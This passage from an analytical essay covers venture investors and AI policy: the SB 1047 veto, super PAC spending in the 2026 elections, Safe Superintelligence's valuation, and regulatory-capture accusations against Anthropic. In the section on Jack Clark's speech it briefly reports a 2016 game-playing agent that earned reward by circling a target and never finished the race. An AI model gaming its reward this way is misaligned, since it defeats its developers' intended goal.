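The firms had a better case on open models. Many startups build their products on models that larger companies release for free. If a company such as Meta had been held responsible for changes other people made to its models, it might have stopped releasing them, which would have hurt startups well below the threshold. Opponents also argued that the threshold would cover more companies as training budgets grew. Supporters could reply that the bill required only reasonable care, and that a model able to cause mass casualties is a poor candidate for free release.

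Anjney Midha, one of the partners who argued publicly against the safety bill, had invested his own money in Anthropic, a safety-focused company. Anthropic itself tentatively supported the amended version, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards even to the basic functions of the models it covered, and that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The firms had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would reach too many companies. It's hard to say how much their campaign mattered, since OpenAI, Meta and several prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

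A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require yearly outside audits or a way to shut models down.

### From one state's bill to all of them

While SB 1047 was before California's legislature, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out the firm's political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech", and promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party or of their positions on anything else. This warning to politicians differed from the essays of 2023, which were meant to change people's minds about AI.

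The firm also supported efforts in Washington to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel those laws by itself.

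The case for a single national standard is that a startup with two lawyers can't follow fifty sets of rules as easily as Google can, and that a model trained in one state is used in all of them. In December 2025 Andreessen Horowitz proposed that Congress set one standard for what developers must disclose about their models, while states keep the power to punish harmful uses.

Critics reply that the ten-year ban would have removed state rules without replacing them, because Congress had passed no general AI safety law. The firm's later proposal partly meets this objection, but it would still stop a state from requiring the precautions in SB 1047 if Congress chose not to require them. Disagreement about overriding state laws may therefore come from different expectations of how strict Congress will be.

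### Who paid for Leading the Future

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the group aimed to counter "doomer" voices and support "sensible guardrails". Fortune (2025) lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among its other supporters.

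The organisers announced more than $100 million at the launch. By the following April they claimed over $140 million for the super PAC and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The official filings show less. NOTUS, a news site, reports that the super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025. Nearly all of it came from Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, each of whom gave $12.5 million. The super PAC raised another $25 million in early 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

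Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's election tracker, puts the network's total at $80.8 million. This seems to double-count $5 million that the super PAC passed to an affiliate, so the true figure is probably nearer $76 million. About two-thirds came from Andreessen and Horowitz, and most of the rest from the Brockmans. The announced total may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliate that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

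It isn't always clear where the money went, either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network sent over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, and the two share a strategist. Such a group tries to make an example of a few opponents to warn other politicians. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

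### The contest over Alex Bores

The network's first big target was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026.

Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Rogelberg gives $19 million, which includes spending by other groups in favour of AI safety. The race drew more than $40 million of outside money and was the most expensive House primary of the year.

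Reporters' common description of Public First as Anthropic's network needs some qualification. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it went towards elections. The condition limits how the nonprofit can use that money, though the gift could still free other donors' money for elections. A Public First leader told NOTUS that the goal was to reassure candidates that they could raise AI policy without fear of being destroyed.

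Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. The result was hardly a victory for the light regulation Leading the Future wanted, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, and at least $15 million of advertising supporting Bores must also have made him better known, an effect that can't be separated from the backlash in a single race.

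Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On that view, Leading the Future might still gain if lawmakers elsewhere concluded that writing an AI bill would bring $8 million in attack ads, though they might equally conclude that it would bring $15 million in support.

### The November results

Both networks spent far less after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and suggests the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

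The table shows some of the closer races, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: most of $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Buckhout lost |
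| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

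The election was a poor test of what voters think about AI safety, because Democrats did well across the country and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which network had supported them. Public First nevertheless called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can oppose data centres without having thought about whether AI could cause human extinction.

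Leading the Future also supported many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes crypto groups doing the same to reward friendly politicians and improve their win rates. Fairshake supported the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat again despite $64 million of crypto spending, so the crypto strategy that Leading the Future copied looks less frightening than it did in 2024. But the network still has just over $20 million, and winners from safe seats who are grateful for its support can vote on AI laws.

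### How much the portfolio explains

Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor who profits when AI companies face fewer rules is probably one too. Andreessen Horowitz bought OpenAI shares two months before the essay appeared. It later invested in the French lab Mistral, in Elon Musk's xAI and in Safe Superintelligence, whose founder takes the danger of AI very seriously. Andreessen didn't hide his firm's financial interest, and ended the essay by saying that the firm was thrilled to back as many AI engineers as it could.

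The $50 million that the firm's founders gave to Leading the Future could have paid for itself by preventing even a small fall in the value of the firm's AI shares. Suppose the firm held $10 billion of these shares and kept 20 percent of the profits. A law that cut their value by 2.5 percent would cost the firm itself $50 million, although no donor can be sure of changing a law.

The firm's choice of ally also fits its investments better than its stated principles. *The Little Tech Agenda* warns that big companies use politics to crush startups, yet Leading the Future's other main donor is the president of OpenAI, one of the biggest AI companies. Andreessen and Horowitz could answer that the danger comes only from incumbents who want more rules, but light regulation also suits OpenAI, in which their firm owns a stake.

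Financial interest doesn't fully explain investors' views on AI risk. Point Nine also makes money from technology startups, yet its blog argued that Andreessen was wrong about AI risk. Andreessen's optimism is also much older than the AI boom. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* places the 2023 essay alongside *Why Software Is Eating the World* and *It's Time to Build*, which he published in 2011 and 2020. The firm was still promoting his ideas when it reissued a 2023 discussion as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026). Someone who believes that technology solves most problems is likely to become a technology investor, so his beliefs may have led to his investments as much as the reverse.

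The firm's portfolio probably explains the scale and timing of the campaign better than it explains what Andreessen wrote. A firm that cared only about its investments could have complained about inconsistent state laws, as the venture industry's trade body does, without taking a position on whether AI can have goals. Calling people worried about AI a cult was also commercially risky, because they include some of the best AI researchers, whose companies a venture firm would want to fund.

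## Safe Superintelligence: billions for a lab without a product

In September 2024, while Andreessen Horowitz was fighting California's AI safety bill, it also helped finance Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab that promised to work only on building safe AI. Ilya Sutskever had started SSI that June, seven months after he and three other directors fired Sam Altman from OpenAI. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. SSI has since raised about $8 billion and has not yet released anything. Anthropic's investors could say that safety helps sell a model, but SSI has no customers, so its investors needed another reason to invest or a willingness to wait a long time for returns.

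### One goal and no releases

Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, according to Hetzner (2024). In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product", with no interim products. It planned to improve its AI "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it described safety and capabilities as technical problems. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety" rather than the "trust and safety" work of internet companies. A venture firm could back this plan and oppose SB 1047 without contradicting itself, because the plan relied on engineering and needed no new laws.

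SSI's first round raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel. They can't have expected early sales. *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival* reports that SSI's chief executive told Reuters there would probably be no product for a few years.

SSI's valuation then rose very quickly. By February 2025 the company was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*. It eventually raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. According to Wikipedia's article *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, it had about 20 employees at the time, so it was valued at about $1.6 billion per employee.

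Meta reportedly tried to buy the company a few months later, but SSI refused. Gross left his post as chief executive to join Meta, and Sutskever took over. He told staff and investors that SSI would stay independent, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI. Both companies called the investment substantial but gave no figure. Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion, according to Zhidongxi's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). SSI said the deal would multiply its computing power by ten within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," it wrote in a post quoted in Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

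*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion by adding up the three reported rounds. Zhidongxi cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would make the total about $12 billion. FutureSearch warns that commercial databases contradict each other on SSI and considers the three rounds a better guide. SSI's staff has grown to about 50.

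SSI had still released no model, product, paper or demonstration by 25 November 2026. In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then announced that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. Casado didn't name the developer, but others quickly guessed SSI, according to Jiqizhixin's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). SSI released no model that month, nor after further rumours in October.

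### What the investors may have been buying

Nvidia's public reason for the deal came from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in the announcement praised Sutskever's breakthroughs "at the foundation of modern AI, beginning with AlexNet" (Nvidia, 2026). AlexNet was a 2012 image recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously. Huang said he looked forward to more breakthroughs on Nvidia's machines. He did not mention safety, although the announcement elsewhere says that SSI is working towards a "robustly aligned" AI, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend.

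Nvidia also said it invested after getting rare access to SSI's secret research. It therefore had more to go on than a famous name, though outsiders cannot judge what it saw.

A chipmaker has other reasons to invest. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and Yu's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026) presents the deal as a way to move a prominent lab onto Nvidia's hardware. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI will probably return the money by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia has made similar deals with labs that don't present themselves as safety companies, so its investment in SSI is poor evidence that it was paying for safety.

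The excitement in August was also about what the supposed model could do. Globes reported speculation that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after training, by updating itself as it reads a document. Some experts thought this would make the model safer too, but Globes considered it far from certain that SSI had built a safer AI. Nobody had confirmed that the model was SSI's.

An investor who did care about catastrophe could make a reasonable case for SSI. A lab with no products has less reason to rush one out, and if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it might as well be a scientist who takes the danger seriously. But this investor would struggle to tell whether the money was doing any good. SSI hasn't published its safety research, so outsiders can't check its claim that safety stays ahead of capabilities, and other labs can't use its methods. Secrecy may also stop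 dangerous techniques from spreading, but that benefit would be just as hard to observe.

SSI's founding statement says that its investors are "aligned" with its goal and that its business model protects it from short-term commercial pressure. SSI's refusal to sell to Meta fits this, because a sale might have given investors a quick profit. But Globes reports that some investors are now thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The report gives no source for this and doesn't name the investors. If the report is right, some investors are less patient than the founding statement implied.

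Sutskever has become more open to early releases. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually. That could be a concession to investors, or he could have decided that people need experience with a powerful system before they can make it safe.

### How likely success would have to be

Whatever investors thought of Sutskever, they had to decide whether a $32 billion valuation was too high. Suppose SSI becomes worth $1 trillion if it succeeds, slightly more than Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, and nothing if it fails. SSI will probably need to sell many more shares to pay for computing power, so suppose also that later rounds halve the investor's stake.

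An investor who put in $10 million at a $32 billion valuation would own about 0.031 percent of SSI. Later rounds would dilute that to about 0.016 percent, which would be worth roughly $156 million, or 15.6 times the investment, if SSI succeeded. To expect a venture fund's usual threefold return, the investor would have to believe that the chance of success was 19 percent (3 ÷ 15.6). A 6.4 percent chance would be enough to break even on average.

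The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Valuation on entry | Value if successful | Share of stake left | Return if successful | Chance needed to triple money | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $1 trillion | half | 15.6 times | 19% | 6.4% |
| $32 billion | $1 trillion | a quarter | 7.8 times | 38% | 13% |
| $32 billion | $3 trillion | half | 47 times | 6.4% | 2.1% |
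| $32 billion | $300 billion | half | 4.7 times | 64% | 21% |
| $5 billion | $1 trillion | half | 100 times | 3% | 1% |

Investors in the first round needed only a 3 percent chance of success to justify investing. At a $32 billion valuation, an investor had to believe that success was far more likely or expect a much larger return. SSI had published nothing between the two rounds, so a new investor would have needed private information, greater confidence in Sutskever or higher hopes for AI in general.

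Investors might not lose everything if SSI failed, because another company could buy it for its researchers. If they recovered half their money, the chance of success needed to triple their money on average would fall only from 19 to 17 percent. A fallback matters more to an investor content to break even, because the chance needed would fall from 6.4 to 3.3 percent.

If SSI spent Nvidia's whole $5 billion investment on Nvidia's systems, and half of that was profit, Nvidia would get back half its money whether or not the research worked. The benefit is smaller if Nvidia could have sold the same systems to someone else, but it helps explain why a supplier might accept a price that a pension fund would refuse.

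The real chance of success is harder to estimate. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 research-led AI startups that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, in an analysis published by the Chinese news site Sina in *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Most of these "neolabs", as investors call them, had no revenue. If one became worth $1 trillion and the investors in all 119 still owned a combined 28 percent of it, they would triple their money as a group even if the other 118 went bankrupt.

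That is a decent argument for funding neolabs in general, but most investors own shares in only a few of them. If exactly one of the 119 succeeds, the average lab has a 0.8 percent chance. An investor who bought SSI shares at $32 billion and hoped to triple their money would have to think SSI was about 23 times as likely to succeed as the average lab.

SSI may well be better placed than average. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares six of the best-funded neolabs and calls SSI the most credible challenger to the frontier labs, based on its money and access to computing power. Its median forecast for when SSI will have a frontier model is April 2031, which is within the life of a fund that invested in 2025. But a frontier model alone would not make the company worth $1 trillion.

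FutureSearch also gives a median forecast of $35 billion for SSI's most recently reported valuation at the end of 2027, with a 10 percent chance that it exceeds $100 billion, about three times the 2025 price. The median is less informative than it seems because SSI may not disclose a new valuation, which would leave the old figure as the latest. The forecast also concerns what the next investors will pay, and they, like earlier investors, could misjudge what the company is worth.

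### Did the word "safe" change the price?

Other famous researchers have raised similar sums without putting safety at the centre of their plans. The closest comparison is Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded in February 2025. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation*, it raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Other examples are AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had led AI research at Meta, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver of Google DeepMind.

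| Lab | First large round | Valuation | Share sold | What the lab wants to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion, 2024 | $5 billion | 20% | Safe superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion, 2025 | $12 billion | 17% | AI that customers can adapt |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, 2026 | $4.5 billion | 23% | An alternative to language models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, 2026 | $5.1 billion | 22% | AI that learns from its own experience |

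(The shares assume that each valuation includes the new money.)

Each lab sold roughly a fifth of itself, so the valuation in a first round seems to depend largely on how much money the founders want. SSI would probably have given up a larger share than the others if investors had seen its safety mission as a burden, and might have given up a smaller one if they had been willing to pay extra for it. But SSI raised its money earliest, when prices for such labs were probably lower, so investors may have paid a small premium despite the similar terms.

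Neither of the two labs founded by former OpenAI leaders had a product when investors valued SSI at $32 billion in April 2025 and Thinking Machines at $12 billion three months later. SSI's focus on safety might explain some of that gap. Other differences might too, since SSI was raising its second large round and Thinking Machines its first, and Sutskever is a more celebrated scientist than Murati. Comparing only two companies can't show how much each factor mattered.

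Valuations also rise steeply at AI companies without a safety mission. FutureSearch records that Reflection AI, which promises models that anyone can download, rose in valuation from about $545 million in March 2025 to $8 billion that October. It reportedly raised more in spring 2026 at a valuation of $25 billion, not counting the new money, and released its first flagship model only in October 2026.

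Thinking Machines, meanwhile, has started selling a service for adapting models, called Tinker. Its own model, Inkling, ranked thirteenth on a widely used index when it was released, according to FutureSearch. By November 2026 the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to Statsenko in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. A third of its team had left by then. If investors in these labs are mainly paying for talent, it is odd that the valuation more than tripled while so many of the staff left. The products may have reassured investors, or Nvidia's promise of at least a gigawatt of computing systems may have.

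Investors will fund a lab with no revenue even if it doesn't call itself safe. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) counted nine AI companies that, in the first eight months of 2026, passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding. Only one, a maker of robotic hands, was profitable. Huxiu concludes that investors backed the companies for their founders' CVs. In December Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

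### Hype or a rational long shot

The first argument that hype set SSI's price is that its valuation rose more than sixfold in about seven months while the public learned nothing about its research. The Leonis analysis compares the funding of neolabs to an auction for researchers, in which strong demand in one round becomes a reason to charge more in the next. Prices could rise this way for years without anyone learning whether the technology works. Leonis is a venture firm, so it may benefit from persuading people that its rivals overpay.

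Some investors may also back new labs because they missed OpenAI and Anthropic. Huxiu's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, describes funds that see these labs as another chance and pay high prices to invest. Even funds that doubt a lab's prospects may hope to sell their shares to a more enthusiastic buyer.

The same article explains how a headline price can mislead. Sequoia and others first put $11 million into Ineffable Intelligence at a valuation of about $55 million before their investment. About a month later, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation more than 70 times higher: $4 billion before the new money, or $5.1 billion after it. The press reported only the higher price. The chief executive of another startup accused Sequoia of making a habit of such deals. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, called this unfair and said that later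 investors had freely offered far more than the early ones were willing to pay. Most of Sequoia's money reportedly went in at the higher price, which supports Maguire. Even so, the $5.1 billion valuation did not reflect Sequoia's original judgement of the company.

The opposing argument is that neolabs offer investors an unusual opportunity. Leonis points out that most scientific startups need many years to turn a discovery into sales, whereas an AI lab with a better model can find paying customers within months. Sutskever helped produce several of the advances that made the industry valuable, including the GPT models and OpenAI's first reasoning model. In early 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked in *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?* why money kept flowing to model makers with no product when cheap rivals were threatening their margins. The question was fair,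 but an investor who passed on Anthropic that spring because of it would have missed a more than fifteenfold rise in its valuation by the following May.

Investors remember Anthropic, but it is an exception. S&P Global (2026) looked at 14 companies that had been leaders in generative AI two years earlier and found that nine had stalled, judging by their valuations. Most of the nine had raised no more money or had changed strategy because they could not keep up with the leading labs.

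FutureSearch objects more specifically that anyone funding a neolab is betting against superintelligence arriving soon. If AI starts to automate AI research in the next few years, the labs that already have the most computing power will reach superintelligence before SSI. On this view, SSI's investors can win only if today's methods stall and a different approach takes over. Sutskever has argued along these lines that current models generalise much worse than people and that progress will again depend on new ideas. FutureSearch replies that every prediction of a plateau has so far been wrong.

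However, an investor can back both companies. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz also own shares in OpenAI, so their stakes in SSI can serve as insurance in case OpenAI's approach fails. Those stakes can be worth buying even if they probably won't pay off, but they can still be overpriced.

The investors' memos from 2025 would help settle the matter. If the investors estimated the size of a success, the likely dilution and the odds, and concluded that a $32 billion valuation was still low enough, they were making a calculated bet, even if SSI later fails. If they mostly listed the other firms that were investing, hype is the better explanation. The valuation at which Nvidia invested would also be informative, because Nvidia saw the research and most people haven't. A valuation well above $32 billion would suggest that the research impressed Nvidia, though it might also have paid more because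 it wanted to sell chips.

Future funding rounds could test more clearly whether investors are responding to SSI's research. Leonis notes that investors in drug companies wait for the results of clinical trials, which have to meet targets set in advance. SSI could agree on similar targets with its investors and let outside researchers check the results in private, without releasing a model. If its valuation then rose after successes and fell after failures, investors would be responding to the research. SSI's silence alone is weak evidence against it, because the company told investors from the start that they would have to wait.

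## The charge of regulatory capture: Sacks, Gurley and Lonsdale against Anthropic

SSI's plan to build safe AI needed no new laws, but Anthropic has asked for several. Some well-known investors think it wants them mainly to hold back competitors, which would be regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture investor then serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge famous on 14 October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

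### The essay that Sacks was answering

Sacks was responding to a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but when people turn the light on AI, Clark said, they find "a real and mysterious creature". He added that some people are spending a great deal of money to convince them that it is just a tool.

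Clark was afraid partly because he had spent a decade watching more computing power produce new abilities, despite his own scepticism, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He thinks developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so they can't fully predict how a system will behave. His example is a program that colleagues were training to play a boat-racing game in 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. The program kept scoring by driving its boat in circles, hitting the same target and catching fire, and it never finished the race. Clark was also afraid because AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

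The boat is a good example of a system that earns its reward in a way its developers didn't want. It doesn't show that a much more capable system would be dangerous, and Clark's claim that today's language models have the same problem is an analogy. He also chose words that were easy to misread. He said he was sure the pile of clothes was "coming to life", although he explains in his preface that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is self-aware.

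Clark's requests were modest. He wanted AI companies to listen to people outside the industry, and he wanted the public to force the companies to share what they knew, including economic data and details about systems that pursue the wrong goals. He did not propose licences or any limit on startups. But his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" does help Sacks's case.

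### Anthropic's reply and Hoffman's defence

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported SB 53, the California law on safety plans and incident reports, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Amodei said the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

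Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, also defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". He put Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same group and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Hoffman disclosed that Greylock owned shares in Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose lab xAI was missing from Hoffman's list, endorsed Sacks in one word, and neither man's reply addressed the exemption.

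### Gurley, Baker and Lonsdale

Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber, had already warned about regulatory capture in AI in 2023, when he praised Meta's freely available model Llama 2. Fortune (2023) pointed out that venture investors might themselves gain if their startups could compete more easily with the leading labs.

By June 2026 Gurley was less sure that regulatory capture explained Anthropic's warnings about AI. He told the *All-In* podcast that he had never seen a company lead its field while criticising it so much. According to NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors*, he had first attributed the warnings to appearances and regulatory capture, but now had a "Dr Frankenstein theory". He said he had met people excited about building a species superior to humans, and he thought Anthropic's staff believed they were "midwifing a deity". *VC Bill Gurley Says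 Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026) quotes him as unsure which theory frightened him more.

The evidence for the Frankenstein theory is weak. Gurley didn't name the people he had met. He also relied on *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's hopeful essay about AI and medicine, science and the economy. Its title comes from a poem about machines watching over people. "Sounds like overlord to me," Gurley said. A borrowed title is little evidence of a company's plans, and Amodei's passage about AI systems running the economy described this as a possibility.

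The two theories also conflict. If Anthropic's leaders really believe they are creating something superior to humanity, they are not inventing the danger to win favourable laws, even if they are deluded. If Gurley is right that people with this ambition run one of the world's most capable labs, that is an argument for more outside supervision of Anthropic, which is roughly what the company says it wants.

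In August another guest on the same podcast, the SSI investor Gavin Baker, made a more specific accusation. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's staff denied it. Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics* reports that Baker thanked one of them for setting the record straight and said his broader concern was how Amodei talked about risk and regulation. After this exchange, Baker's second-hand claim is worth little as evidence.

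Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and runs the venture firm 8VC, has criticized Anthropic despite owning a small stake in it. In September 2026 he said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could let an oligopoly control AI policy. He also said that "safety is a real thing" and that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*).

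Lonsdale can profit from Anthropic and oppose its politics without contradiction, because he thinks it is an excellent business with harmful political aims. If Anthropic did capture its regulators, his small stake would probably gain value, but his other startups might lose. He also complained that people at OpenAI were paying outside groups to advocate stronger regulation, but the best-known political donor there, Greg Brockman, has funded the opposite side through Leading the Future, which Lonsdale also supports.

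### How the argument works

Critics seldom spell out the whole argument. It needs four claims:

1. Safety rules cost small companies proportionally more than large ones.
2. Anthropic knows this and wants the rules partly for that reason.
3. It exaggerates the danger of AI in order to get them.
4. People should therefore discount its warnings.

Much of this reasoning goes back to the American economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase Marc Andreessen later borrowed for his essay. Yandle's own example was laws that close liquor shops on Sundays, not Prohibition. These laws let bootleggers sell illegal alcohol while the shops are shut. A politician can repeat the Baptists' moral case in public and quietly take the bootleggers' money, so a rule with both kinds of supporter is more likely to pass and to last.

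Yandle's theory helps explain how rules survive. It doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about drink, or that they are bootleggers in disguise. A company can be both Baptist and bootlegger if it sincerely fears a danger and would profit from rules against it. Opponents of a rule can also have both motives. Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen accused large companies of lobbying against open-source AI while he sat on the board of Meta, then the best-known American company releasing open models.

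### Whether the rules burden small companies

The first claim is often true. Suppose that complying with a law costs any company $2 million a year. That would be 20 percent of revenue for a startup earning $10 million, and 0.003 percent for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reached about $65 billion by August 2026. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent.

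Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, accepts that big chains find rules easier to follow, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws. The comparison favors Kahn's argument, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. In AI, the cost of computing power is probably a bigger barrier to entry than any safety rule proposed so far. Even Konwinski, who wants more open research, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. A company able to spend that much can also afford to write a safety plan.

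SB 53 also has size thresholds meant to prevent this harm. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller developer that trains a model that large still has to publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious incidents. But an ordinary startup that builds a product on somebody else's model has no such duties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the $2 million in the example would be 0.4 percent of revenue.

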